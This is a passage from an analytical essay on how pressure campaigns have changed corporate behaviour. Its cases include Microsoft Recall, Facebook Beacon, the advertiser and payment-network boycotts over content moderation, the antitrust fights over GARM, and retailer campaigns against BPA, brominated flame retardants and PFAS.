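Security researchers tested an early version and found that this offered little protection. Recall kept a record of the user's activity in a large unencrypted database that was easy to steal, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024). Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft threat analyst, called the feature a "disaster" and warned that criminals could easily adapt existing data-stealing malware to it, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns*. Others quickly wrote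 tools that could exploit the weakness.

Microsoft responded within three weeks of the announcement, saying on 7 June that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on and that the company would add encryption. On 13 June it took Recall out of the public launch planned for the 18th and sent it to volunteer testers first. It said in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that it wanted to meet its standards for quality and security. The Record's *Microsoft shelves Recall feature release after security uproar* (2024) attributes the withdrawal to the backlash from security and privacy experts, and adds that a Microsoft vice president had acknowledged their criticism in a blog post.

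The experts had more effect on Recall's design than on the Pentium III's, partly because of timing. Zero-Knowledge Systems broke Intel's off switch when the Pentium III was already a finished product, and Intel needed a new chip to remove the serial number altogether. Recall's critics published their findings before the general release, when Microsoft could still rewrite the software. Their complaints were also specific enough for an engineer to act on, since a demand to encrypt the database is easier to meet and to check than a general demand to respect privacy.

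Microsoft still released Recall for Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, keeping it switched off by default. The changes improved the product for people who had objected to its insecure database, and anyone who objected to a computer photographing its own screen could decline to use it. Microsoft had built part of a product launch around Recall, so repairing it was better for the company than dropping it.

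### Facebook Beacon (2007–09)

Beacon was more closely tied to revenue than any of these, because Facebook had designed it to help sell advertising. From November 2007 it told members' friends what the members did on other websites, such as renting a film from Blockbuster or buying something from Overstock. A small warning appeared in the corner of the browser for about 20 seconds. Facebook treated a lack of response as consent, according to the Associated Press' *Facebook to end Beacon tracking tool in settlement* (2009).

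On 20 November the campaign group MoveOn started a protest group on Facebook, and more than 50,000 members joined in nine days. The press reported that a woman's boyfriend had learned from Beacon about the present she had bought him. Overstock suspended its use of Beacon on 21 November and said it would not resume unless customers had to opt in. Travelocity, which Facebook had named as a launch partner, had still not started using Beacon when Facebook changed the program, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Revamps Beacon Program Amid Protests*.

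Facebook made Beacon opt-in at the end of November. A week later it let users turn the programme off completely, and Mark Zuckerberg apologised. "We simply did a bad job with this release," he wrote in Facebook's *Announcement* (2007).

Nineteen users sued in August 2008, and in a settlement the following year Facebook agreed to end Beacon permanently and pay $9.5 million. About $6.5 million of that was to set up a privacy foundation with a Facebook executive on its three-member board, and most users received nothing. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, objected that Facebook had closed Beacon voluntarily before anyone sued, whereas the Associated Press treated the closure as part of the settlement. The appeal court's opinion in *Lane v. Facebook* (Judge Hug, 2012) supports Public Citizen on the order of events, but it also records that settlement talks stalled over whether the closure should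 be permanent. The lawsuit therefore seems to have made an existing closure permanent.

The year before, more than 700,000 people had protested when Facebook introduced the News Feed, which gathers friends' activity into a single stream, according to *Facebook Drops Online Tracking* (2007). Zuckerberg apologised for parts of it but kept the feature. During the Beacon dispute, a Facebook vice president cited this as evidence that people come to "fall in love" with things they first dislike.

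The News Feed complicates the explanation that new features are easy to stop. It was new, Facebook could have removed it, and the crowd against it was 14 times the size of MoveOn's against Beacon. The difference was that Facebook thought the News Feed was worth much more. Beacon was losing partners within weeks and, as the Associated Press noted, never really caught on. A feature's newness seems to matter only when it means the company loses less by withdrawing it.

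Beacon never returned, but Facebook Connect grew out of it, letting people log in to other websites with their Facebook accounts and share what they did there with Facebook. The Associated Press thought Connect gave users the control that Beacon had denied them. The off switch of December 2007 had been limited. Zuckerberg's post disclosed that partners might still send Facebook the actions of people who had opted out, though Facebook promised not to store them.

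### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica (2018–19)

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained information on tens of millions of Facebook users. The information came from a personality quiz app that collected data on the people who took the quiz and on their friends. This time the objections were to the collection and sharing of personal data in general, which Facebook could not withdraw as it had withdrawn Beacon.

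Users urged each other to leave under the hashtag #DeleteFacebook, and politicians demanded explanations. Facebook restricted the data outside apps could collect. This dealt with the kind of leak that had caused the scandal, but the company continued to collect users' data itself.

The campaign had no visible effect on Facebook's business. Revenue rose 37 percent, from $40.7 billion in 2017 to $55.8 billion in 2018, and most of the 2018 total came from targeted advertising. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) put daily users in the United States and Canada at more than 185 million, about the same as the 184 million Facebook had reported at the end of 2017. Some people left, and the company might have grown faster without the scandal. But a boycott that doesn't visibly reduce users or revenue gives managers little reason to change how the company makes money.

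Besides dependence on revenue, the difficulty of switching could explain the failure. People who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, and two of the obvious alternatives, Instagram and WhatsApp, belonged to the same company. This fits Egorov and Harstad's expectation that boycotts work where customers can easily switch. This case is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, and both may be right.

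The FTC achieved more. It confirmed that it was investigating within two weeks of the first reports, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data. One charge was that Facebook had asked for phone numbers to secure people's accounts and then used them for advertising. The penalty was nearly 20 times the largest previous penalty in a privacy or data-security case, according to Hunton's *FTC Announces Record-Breaking Facebook Settlement Order* (2019). It equaled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

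The order's other terms mostly concerned how Facebook makes decisions. As Hunton and JD Supra describe them, Facebook had to:

- set up an independent privacy committee on its board;
- review the privacy risks of new products before introducing them;
- submit to regular checks by an independent assessor;
- have Zuckerberg personally certify that the company was complying.

On the scale from statements to measured results, these are organisational changes, and they are stronger than most because an outsider inspects them and a regulator can enforce them. But they did not limit how much data Facebook could gather for advertising. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Rohit Chopra, also objected that the settlement released Facebook from liability for a wide range of conduct not mentioned in the complaint, according to Kelley Drye.

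Nearly five years later, Facebook was collecting a great deal of data from other companies. Consumer Reports and the news site The Markup asked 709 volunteers for the archives of data that Facebook lets its users download. On average, 2,230 companies had sent Facebook information about each volunteer, according to MediaPost. The volunteers were not a random sample, so the average for all users may be higher or lower. Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that it offers tools to help people understand what businesses share with it.

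Much of this information passes directly from other companies' servers to Meta's, "entirely outside of the user's view", a director of EPIC said in EPIC's *The Markup* (2024). Beacon also sent information from shops to Facebook, but it showed that information to the customer's friends, and protests started within two weeks. Without a visible harm like the spoiled present, users are unlikely to notice the data collection, let alone organise against it.

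## Content moderation: pressure through advertisers and payment companies

People who object to what Facebook or YouTube leaves online have little leverage over the company. They pay nothing for the service, and most of them keep using it, as Facebook's users did after Cambridge Analytica. Advertisers are easier to pressure. A car maker doesn't want its advertisement to appear beside a joke about rape, and it can pause its spending in an afternoon.

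Campaigners who want stricter content moderation (deciding what a platform removes, hides or leaves up) have therefore often turned to an intermediary, a business their target depends on. In the cost model's terms, they look for a company that can inflict a large loss *L* on the target at almost no loss to itself. Advertisers fit that description fairly well, and card networks fit it better. But an intermediary with so little at stake may also abandon the campaign as soon as taking part becomes expensive.

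### Four campaigns through advertisers

In May 2013 the American group Women, Action & the Media and the writers Laura Bates and Soraya Chemaly published an open letter about Facebook pages that made fun of rape and domestic violence. They asked Facebook to treat such material as hate speech and to train its moderators to recognise and remove it. Supporters sent companies screenshots of their advertisements on the pages. Nissan's British arm and the Nationwide building society were among the companies that suspended their advertising.

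Within a week, Facebook admitted that its systems had not worked well enough and promised to revise its guidelines and retrain its moderators. A month later it also said it would stop showing advertisements on pages with violent or sexual content. That solved the advertisers' problem but left the pages up. In all these campaigns, advertisers mostly want "brand safety", meaning that their advertisements stay away from offensive material, while campaigners want the material removed.

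In 2017 the *Times* of London reported that well-known brands' advertisements were running on YouTube videos by Islamist and neo-Nazi extremists, who could earn a share of the advertising money. The British government and the *Guardian* suspended their advertising, and large American companies such as AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson followed. The advertisers wanted Google, YouTube's owner, to assure them that their advertisements wouldn't appear on such videos again, though nobody issued a formal list of demands.

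Google gave advertisers more control over where their advertisements appeared, and it stopped placing any on channels with fewer than 10,000 views in total. In January 2018 it raised the minimum to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. It also promised to have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules. Google had changed both its product and its organisation, but many of these changes hurt small video-makers. People who had never posted anything extreme lost their advertising income because Google did not consider channels with such small audiences worth checking.

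The Stop Hate for Profit campaign of 2020 was far better organised. The Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP, Color of Change and other civil-rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for the month of July. They published ten demands, including that Facebook appoint a senior executive for civil rights, submit to independent audits of hate and misinformation, refund advertisers whose advertisements had run beside content it later removed, and close groups devoted to white supremacy or Holocaust denial. Unilever, Coca-Cola and Starbucks cut back, although some participants paused their advertising only in the United States.

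Mark Zuckerberg told employees that the advertisers would soon be back and that he wouldn't change policy over a small share of revenue. But Facebook banned blackface and claims that Jews control the world in August, the QAnon conspiracy movement in October, and Holocaust denial a week later. It hired a vice president for civil rights in January 2021. It is hard to say how much of this the boycott achieved, because Facebook had commissioned a civil-rights audit two years earlier, the murder of George Floyd had set off protests across the country, and an election was approaching.

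Facebook also began to publish an estimate of how often people saw hate speech. The estimate fell from 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content in the third quarter of 2020 to 3 a year later. This appears to be a measured fall in harm, the last of the five steps, but Facebook defined hate speech and did the counting itself. Internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen also suggested that it acted on only a few percent of the hate speech on the site.

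The campaign against Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X, partly aimed to keep what earlier campaigns had won. More than 40 groups wrote to Twitter's 20 largest advertisers, asking them to leave if Musk weakened its moderation. He laid off much of the staff, restored thousands of suspended accounts and stopped enforcing the rule against misinformation about Covid-19. A year later, Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and the watchdog group Media Matters published screenshots of large companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi content. X said Media Matters had manipulated its feed to produce the screenshots. IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising, and Musk told departing advertisers, in obscene terms, to stay away. X offered advertisers new tools for avoiding particular words and accounts but didn't restore the old rules.

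| Campaign | Advertisers that paused | Revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2013 | About 15 | Facebook's grew 53 percent in that quarter |
| YouTube, 2017 | About 250 | Alphabet's (Google's parent) grew 23 percent that year |
| Facebook, 2020 | More than 1,000 | Facebook's grew 22 percent in the quarter that included July |
| X, from 2022 | Half of the top 100 within a month, by Media Matters' count | Advertising revenue fell by about half between 2021 and 2023 |

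How much companies conceded was barely related to how much money they lost. Pressure from about 15 advertisers was enough to win concessions from Facebook in 2013, when it had been a listed company for a year and was still persuading large brands to trust it. X lost far more money than the other companies but conceded the least.

### Why Facebook could absorb the loss and X could not

Facebook had more than nine million advertisers in 2020, most of them small businesses. It said its 100 largest advertisers accounted for 16 percent of its revenue in the second quarter. If all 100 had stopped spending worldwide for the whole of July, Facebook would have lost a third of that 16 percent, or about 5 percent of a quarter's revenue. Based on third-quarter revenue of $21.5 billion, that is roughly $1.1 billion.

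The real loss was probably even smaller. Facebook sells advertising space by auction, so when a large bidder leaves, the next bidder gets the space at a somewhat lower price. Shops that needed customers that week had good reason to buy it. Many of them had moved their trade online because of the pandemic and could not easily give up Facebook in protest. The thousand famous companies that took part were not representative of Facebook's advertisers.

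The boycott threatened Facebook's reputation more than its sales. Facebook's shares fell about 8 percent on 26 June, the day Unilever joined, cutting its market value by some $56 billion, but they recovered within weeks. Also on 26 June, Facebook announced new rules on hateful advertisements and politicians' posts, which gives some support to the view that boycotts work mainly through reputation.

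Twitter was much more exposed than Facebook because it sold mostly brand advertising to large companies and had never built up Facebook's trade with small ones. X's advertising revenue roughly halved from $4.5 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2023, according to MediaPost's report on the stock-market filing of SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns X. It fell to $1.73 billion in 2024, then rose slightly to $1.84 billion in 2025. Engadget's *We just got our first real look at how small X's ad* (2026) found that it was $367 million in the second quarter of 2026, about a third of what Twitter took in during the same quarter of 2022.

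X's head of advertising said in January 2026 that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned, some of them spending more than before. If that is right, many of the other returning advertisers must be spending much less, or smaller advertisers must have left. The wider market can't explain the fall, since Instagram's advertising revenue grew by about a quarter in 2024. But pressure from campaigners doesn't explain all of it either. Fortune (2026) reports that Bruce Daisley, a former Twitter executive, does not attribute the decline to brand safety alone, and Musk's politics and his insults to advertisers gave companies other reasons to leave.

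Musk did not give up his policy, even though Twitter was losing half its main source of income as advertisers left. The cost model would have predicted a concession. It fails here because Musk had bought Twitter in order to loosen its rules, and restoring them would have defeated that purpose. He had also taken the company private, so it had no share price for outside investors to push down.

### Card networks: Pornhub and the games shops

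A website that loses its advertisers can look for others, but it has almost no alternative if it loses Visa and Mastercard, which carry most card payments outside China.

On 4 December 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub, and young people who had struggled to get recordings of themselves taken down. Campaigners had been petitioning against the site for most of the year. Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate, and on 10 December both barred the use of their cards on the site. By then Pornhub had restricted uploads to verified users. On 14 December it removed everything that unverified users had uploaded, which reduced its library from more than 13 million videos to fewer than 5 million.

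No advertiser boycott has produced such a large change so quickly. The change was substantive, and anyone could confirm it by looking at the site. It stopped the anonymous uploads that had brought in much of the abusive material. Nobody has measured how much of that material moved to other sites.

The change also spread beyond Pornhub. From October 2021, Mastercard required banks that serve adult websites to make sure the sites checked the age and identity of everyone shown and reviewed videos before publishing them. A private company had in effect set a rule for an industry in every country where it operates. Some performers who had broken no rules lost a way of being paid as a result. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union asked the FTC to investigate the policy, arguing that it harmed people doing legal work.

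In 2025 campaigners applied the same kind of pressure over fictional content. Collective Shout, an Australian group that opposes the sexualisation of women and girls, objected to video games that depicted rape and incest and were available on the online shops Steam and itch.io. It argued that such games make violence against women seem normal. Collective Shout says it turned to the payment companies after Steam did not answer. In July it published an open letter to the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others.

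Within days, Steam banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of games. Itch.io hid all its adult content, reportedly more than 20,000 items, from search and browsing while it reviewed them. Developers complained that Itch.io gave them no warning and that it also hid games about queer life and surviving abuse. A small store that could lose all its card payments has good reason to remove too much, particularly if it doesn't know which items caused the problem.

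Players then copied the campaigners' method and flooded the card networks with calls and e-mails. Mastercard responded on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which runs Steam, said it had tried to speak to Mastercard directly but had heard only from the processors in between, which cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Each company could therefore blame another for the restrictions. Itch.io began restoring free adult games to its listings, but paid ones had to wait for a processor willing to handle them.

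This is why critics call pressure through payment companies unaccountable. A legislature that wanted to ban these games would have to define them, debate the definition and defend it in court, whereas a card network can ban them with an ambiguous contract clause. A developer who loses a listing has nobody to appeal to. Supporters of the Pornhub campaign can reasonably reply that the victims had tried the site's own complaint process, the law had been slow, and a payment company should not take a fee on recordings of crimes. That defense does not extend to legal fiction, but the same pressure works equally well against it.

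### Meta changes direction

The public disagrees about whether removing content is safety or censorship. While civil-rights groups were asking Facebook to remove more, conservatives were accusing it of suppressing their views, and in 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to limit what large platforms could take down. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

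On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Since 2016 it had paid outside organisations to assess viral claims, and had shown posts rated false to fewer people. Meta said it would replace the programme with notes written and rated by users. It also narrowed its hate-speech rules and set its automated systems to look mainly for illegal and severe violations. It would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them.

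Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been politically biased, that the company's systems made too many mistakes, and that the recent election felt like a cultural tipping point. His complaint about mistakes had merit, since filters that screen billions of posts inevitably remove many harmless ones. But Trump had threatened him with prison the year before, and when a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said, "Probably." Zuckerberg may have disliked the stricter rules all along and dropped them as soon as it was safe, in which case the concessions of 2020 lasted only while the balance of pressure favored them.

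Meta's revised rules kept the bans on Holocaust denial and blackface that the company had added in the summer and autumn of 2020. But Meta deleted a ban on calling women household objects or property, language similar to what campaigners had wanted Facebook to treat as hate speech in 2013. It also began allowing users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill.

Meta's figures for the first quarter of 2025 give a rough idea of the effect. Meta said that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half. On Facebook, views of bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 6 or 7 in every 10,000 views to 7 or 8, and views of violent and graphic content rose from 6 or 7 to about 9. These increases are small as proportions, but on a platform of Facebook's size they amount to a very large number of views. The figures also depend on Meta's definitions, and it had just narrowed its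 definition of hate speech.

Advertisers did not repeat the 2020 boycott, and Meta's revenue rose 16 percent that quarter. Its many small advertisers would have protected the company from another boycott anyway. By then, large advertisers also had a new reason to avoid acting together.

### The legal case against advertising boycotts

A brand that stops advertising on a platform by itself loses customers to its competitors and changes nothing. Brands that leave together, or that follow a shared standard, avoid both problems. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which drew up common definitions of harmful content and a "floor" below which no advertisement should appear. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed in September 2020 to adopt common definitions, and some advertisers credited the July boycott.

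However, companies that agree among themselves whom to do business with risk violating antitrust law. The House Judiciary Committee concluded that GARM and its members had organised boycotts and used indirect means to cut off the income of platforms and news outlets they disliked, according to AdNews' *Elon Musk and advertisers make up*. In August 2024, X sued the WFA and several of its members. Within two days, GARM announced it would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the case, Webster (2024) reported in Fortune.

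The courts have so far been unsympathetic to X. A judge had already dismissed its suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had documented hate speech on the site, writing, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," according to Michigan Public (2024). In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the boycott suit because X had not shown the kind of harm federal antitrust law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). A similar suit by the video site Rumble also failed, partly because Rumble had sued in the wrong court, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*.

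X has appealed, and the central dispute is about who counts as a victim. The law professor John Yun objects to the lower court's view that a boycott's target has a claim only if the agreement involves its competitors (*Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, 2026). When members of a trade association bargain jointly with a company, he argues, the harm falls directly on that company. The Justice Department has also taken X's side against the ten advertisers still in the case (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). The advertisers, which include Mars, CVS and Nestlé, reply that X simply lost customers to competitors after Musk bought it (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*). The American Antitrust Institute has asked the appeals court to clarify the doctrine but takes no position on whether the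 boycott harmed competition. As of late November 2026, the court had not revived the suit.

Both sides can find support in older rulings. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected a civil-rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. In 1990 it refused the same protection to lawyers who had jointly stopped taking cases to raise their own fees. An advertiser that avoids Nazi content is partly expressing a view and partly protecting its brand, so it falls somewhere between the two cases.

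X has got much of what it wanted without winning in court. In July 2026, four months after the judge ruled in the WFA's favour, the WFA settled. *WFA and X settle over GARM litigation* (World Federation of Advertisers, 2026) states that the WFA will not restart GARM or form anything similar. An organisation that sets standards for other people's advertisements has little reason to spend years in court defending those standards. Intermediaries join campaigns quickly because they have little at stake, and they leave quickly for the same reason.

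Regulators have gone further than the courts. In 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising agency Omnicom to buy its competitor IPG on condition that it did not coordinate with others to steer advertisements away from publishers because of their politics. Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* objected that combining two such large agencies was far more likely to damage competition in other ways, which the order ignored. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding since 2018, through GARM and a second trade body, to impose common brand-safety standards that targeted "misinformation". The three agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and 'unlawful collusion' between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. After a later order against Havas, FTC orders covered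 all six of the largest agencies. A federal court had approved the orders against the four agencies that the FTC sued.

The FTC's case is stronger than its language about a "conspiracy" might suggest. If the agencies that buy most large companies' advertising agree on what counts as misinformation, a news site can lose its income even though no advertiser decided to avoid it, and it has nobody to appeal to. Game developers make the same complaint about Mastercard. The agencies' defenders can answer that a shared definition saves thousands of advertisers from writing their own, and that no advertiser has a duty to fund anyone. The orders forbid agreements between agencies, so a company can still decide for itself where to advertise, but it can no longer be sure that others will do the same.

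The government's attempt to investigate the campaigners themselves failed. The FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, but in August 2025 a judge blocked the demand as probable retaliation for protected speech. An appeal court kept the block in place by two votes to one (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*). The D.C. Circuit (2025) noted that courts had earlier stopped similar demands by Texas and Missouri. In spring 2026 the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and to two organisations that rate news sites, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. It also promised not to send Media Matters a comparable demand, according to Mondaq. Campaigners in the United States therefore remain free to publish screenshots and ask advertisers to leave, but the advertisers risk a lawsuit if they agree on a joint response.

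In Europe, the strongest pressure on X now comes from a regulator, the European Commission, which ruled in December 2025 that X had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and on giving researchers access to data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Two months later the American government asked to join X's court challenge to the ruling, on X's side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026).

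## Chemicals in products: pressure through retailers and brands

Gunther (2008) reported in *Wal-Mart* that SABIC Innovative Plastics was then the biggest American maker of bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard clear plastic. Few parents had heard of SABIC, and they couldn't boycott it because it sold them nothing directly. But they knew Walmart and the brands of baby bottle on its shelves. Campaigners against a chemical therefore tend to target the retailer or brand, which sells the disputed product under its own name and is easy to embarrass.

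Campaigners typically buy a product, have a laboratory test it, and publish the results with the names of the brand and the retailer. The retailer then restricts the chemical in its purchasing rules. Its suppliers have to ask their own suppliers what is in the plastic or paper, and the chemical maker loses orders. In the cost model's terms, *C* is low for a retailer that can stock another product instead. The retailer makes the decision, even though the chemical maker may lose far more.

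### Bisphenol A in baby bottles

Bisphenol A (BPA) weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. Animal studies had linked small doses to cancer and other illnesses, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food packaging in the United States, saw no problem with it. In February 2008 a campaign group, the Center for Health, Environment and Justice, published tests of baby bottles made by Avent, Evenflo, Dr. Brown's and Disney/First Years and bought at Walmart, Target, CVS and other chains. After holding water at 80°C for a day, the bottles had released between 4.7 and 8.3 parts per billion of BPA, according to ABC News' *Wal-Mart, Target And Other Chains Continue to Sell Baby Bottles* (2008). The test was harsher than warming milk, but the group said it simulated repeated washing. The group also estimated that 95 percent of baby bottles on the market contained BPA.

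The retailers gave in over a few days in April. On a Wednesday, government toxicologists published a draft report expressing "some concern" about BPA. On Thursday Walmart said it would sell only BPA-free baby bottles from early the next year, and on Friday the water-bottle maker Nalgene began its own phase-out, PBS (2008) reported. Canada was about to announce a ban. When Gunther asked why Walmart was dropping a legal product that might be harmless while still selling cigarettes, a spokeswoman said customers wanted the option.

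The attorneys general of three states then asked six bottle brands to stop using BPA, and by March 2009 all six had agreed. No American law required them to stop. A county in New York was still considering what would have been the country's first ban, according to Scientific American's *Companies voluntarily banish BPA from bottles*.

The federal rule came more than three years later, after the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, asked the FDA to withdraw permission for BPA-based plastic in baby bottles and spill-proof cups. The council still defended BPA, but it had polled manufacturers with over 97 percent of the world's capacity for making the plastic, and they knew of no sales for those uses in the United States. The FDA agreed in July 2012, explaining in *Indirect Food Additives* (2012) that it was acting because companies had abandoned these uses and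 that safety had played no part in the decision. The Associated Press (2012) suggested that the request might also help the industry head off tougher laws on other packaging.

The FDA's rule made the removal of BPA from baby bottles durable, because a new manufacturer could no longer bring the old plastic back, but it didn't cause the removal. It is harder to say how much of the earlier retreat the campaigners caused. They had been warning about BPA for more than two years before Walmart acted, which it did the day after government scientists published their concern. Some businesses also stood to gain. Gunther noted that a public relations firm working for the Environmental Working Group, a leading opponent of BPA, had also worked for Born Free, which made BPA-free bottles. Based on the order of events, I think the campaigners showed retailers which products to worry about, and the toxicologists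 and Canada made the worry credible.

The same pressure failed on food cans. When two congressmen asked infant-formula makers to take BPA out of their can linings in 2008, the companies refused. Bottle makers could buy another plastic, but can makers would have had to retool, and it wasn't clear that a safe alternative existed.

Exposure to BPA fell. *Bisphenol A (BPA) Modifies Cancer Signaling Pathways*, a research review, reports that the median level in Americans' urine dropped from 1.9 to 1.3 nanograms per millilitre. Removing BPA from baby bottles can't explain much of a fall across the whole population, so other uses must have declined too. But in some of those uses, a closely related chemical had replaced BPA.

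### Regrettable substitution

Regrettable substitution is the replacement of a hazardous chemical with a similar one that is also hazardous, or that nobody has tested properly. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* explains that similar molecules tend to do similar jobs, so a factory can often switch without changing its equipment or process much. Similar molecules also tend to have similar toxic effects.

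Shop receipts are a good example. Most are printed on heat-sensitive paper, whose coating contains a chemical that makes the text appear. BPA used to do this job, and bisphenol S (BPS) does it just as well. For Ecology Center's *Receipt Deceit* (2023), an environmental group in Michigan tested 374 receipts from large American chains and compared them with its results from 2017:

| Chemical in the coating | 2017 | 2022 |
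|---|---|---|
| BPA | 9% | 0.3% |
| BPS | 84% | 79% |
| No bisphenol | 2% | 20% |

In 2022, few receipts contained BPA, but about four in five still contained a bisphenol.

How much a substitution helps depends on the replacement. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* puts the average oestrogenic potency of BPS at 0.32 times that of BPA, and that of bisphenol F, another substitute, at 1.07 times. If a manufacturer replaces all the BPA in a product with the same amount of either substitute, a test for BPA would show a fall of 100 percent. But about a third of the oestrogenic activity would remain with BPS, and the activity would rise by 7 percent with bisphenol F.

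*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies and found that the hormonal activity of both substitutes was of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. These potencies are only a rough guide to harm, because 25 of the studies used no live animals. BPS passes through skin less easily than BPA, which matters for cashiers, but the EU classes BPS as toxic to reproduction. The switch may have reduced the risk from receipts somewhat, but by much less than the disappearance of BPA suggests.

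Regulators, like campaigners, have made the mistake of targeting a single chemical. The EU restricted BPA in heat-sensitive paper in 2020, and many companies switched to BPS, another bisphenol. Germany has since proposed restricting a group of bisphenols together, according to *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data to Bisphenols, Phthalates, DINCH*.

A demand to remove all bisphenols prevents companies from simply replacing BPA with BPS. Washington state banned every bisphenol in receipt paper from January 2026. Such a demand is harder to win, since suppliers need a chemical that works differently, and it doesn't guarantee a safe replacement. The most common alternative the Ecology Center found, Pergafast 201, has shown no hormonal activity in tests so far, but it is toxic to aquatic life and has a "moderate" hazard score for cancer. Other researchers found two pharmaceuticals in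 a receipt paper whose coating supposedly relied on vitamin C. Campaigners therefore do better if they also ask companies to show that the replacement is safer.

### Greenpeace's electronics ranking and Apple

In 2006, Greenpeace demanded that electronics companies stop using PVC plastic and all brominated flame retardants, which can release dioxins when people burn old equipment to recover the metal. An EU law that took effect that July restricted only two families of these flame retardants and did not restrict PVC.

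In August 2006 Greenpeace published a ranking of 14 manufacturers, with Nokia and Dell at the top and Apple near the bottom, at 2.7 points out of 10. It then ran a campaign called Green My Apple, aimed at Apple's admirers. In May 2007 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, published a letter promising to eliminate PVC and brominated flame retardants by the end of 2008. By late 2009 Apple had done so in its new computers, phones and music players, except for power cords in some countries where it was waiting for safety approval.

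Jobs complained that Greenpeace was grading companies on their plans for the distant future and not on what they were doing. The complaint had some merit, because Dell, which had scored well in the first ranking, later postponed its own deadline for removing the two materials, as did HP and Lenovo. Greenpeace took points off all three, so they faced a greater penalty for breaking a promise than the companies that quietly dropped their emissions targets.

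Jobs also presented the removal as work already under way, so the campaign may have led Apple to announce a deadline more than to change its plans. But the EU's law can't explain why Apple stopped using PVC, and Apple went further than most of its competitors. It limited the total bromine and chlorine in its materials, so a new brominated flame retardant would fail the same test as an old one. The change has also lasted, and in 2026 Apple received the only A in a ranking of 50 retailers' policies on chemicals and plastics.

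### Retailer scorecards and PFAS in packaging

That ranking comes from the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, whose scorecard has graded large retailers since 2016. One of its main targets has been PFAS, a large family of compounds that repel grease and water and barely break down in nature. Researchers have linked them to liver damage, weaker immunity and some cancers. By 2021, 12 companies with about 65,000 stores had pledged to reduce or eliminate PFAS in food packaging, and McDonald's had promised to do so by 2025, according to KTVZ's *Toxic chemical 'Hall of Shame' calls out major retailers for failing*.

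In February 2024 the FDA announced that manufacturers had stopped selling PFAS for grease-proofing food packaging in the United States (FDA, 2024). It said this eliminated the main source of dietary PFAS from authorised food-contact uses. In January 2025 it declared 35 old authorisations no longer effective, which makes the change harder to reverse.

McDonald's wasn't responsible for the first step. It made its pledge in January 2021, six months after manufacturers had agreed with the FDA to phase out one type of PFAS that worried the agency. That type was itself a regrettable substitute, a shorter-chained kind that manufacturers kept selling after they withdrew an older, longer-chained one in 2011.

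Arnold & Porter's *FDA Announces That Manufacturers Are No Longer Selling Food Packaging Grease-Proofing Agents* (2024) points out that manufacturers also stopped selling other types of PFAS about which the FDA had raised no concerns. Retailers probably had more influence over this decision. Their promises to avoid all PFAS would explain it, but so would state laws, which Washington State had started passing in 2018. According to the Food Packaging Forum, Toxic-Free Future's director credited both, calling the combination a "perfect storm".

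Outdoor clothing presents the same difficulty. Toxic-Free Future (2022) gave the retailer REI an F for its policy on PFAS and its competitor Patagonia a B. In February 2023 REI told suppliers to remove PFAS from clothing and cookware, but California had passed a ban on PFAS in most clothing five months earlier.

The latest scorecard raises doubts about whether these gains will last. Toxic-Free Future's *2026 Retailer Report Card* (2026) gives an average grade of D+, the same as in 2024, and 22 of the 45 previously graded retailers scored lower. Walmart and Whole Foods, both former leaders, fell by at least 20 percentage points. Only 10 percent of retailers had public, measurable goals for reducing toxic chemicals or plastics, down from 44 percent two years earlier. Some may have met their old goals without setting new ones, but the share reporting progress also fell, from 68 to 44 percent.

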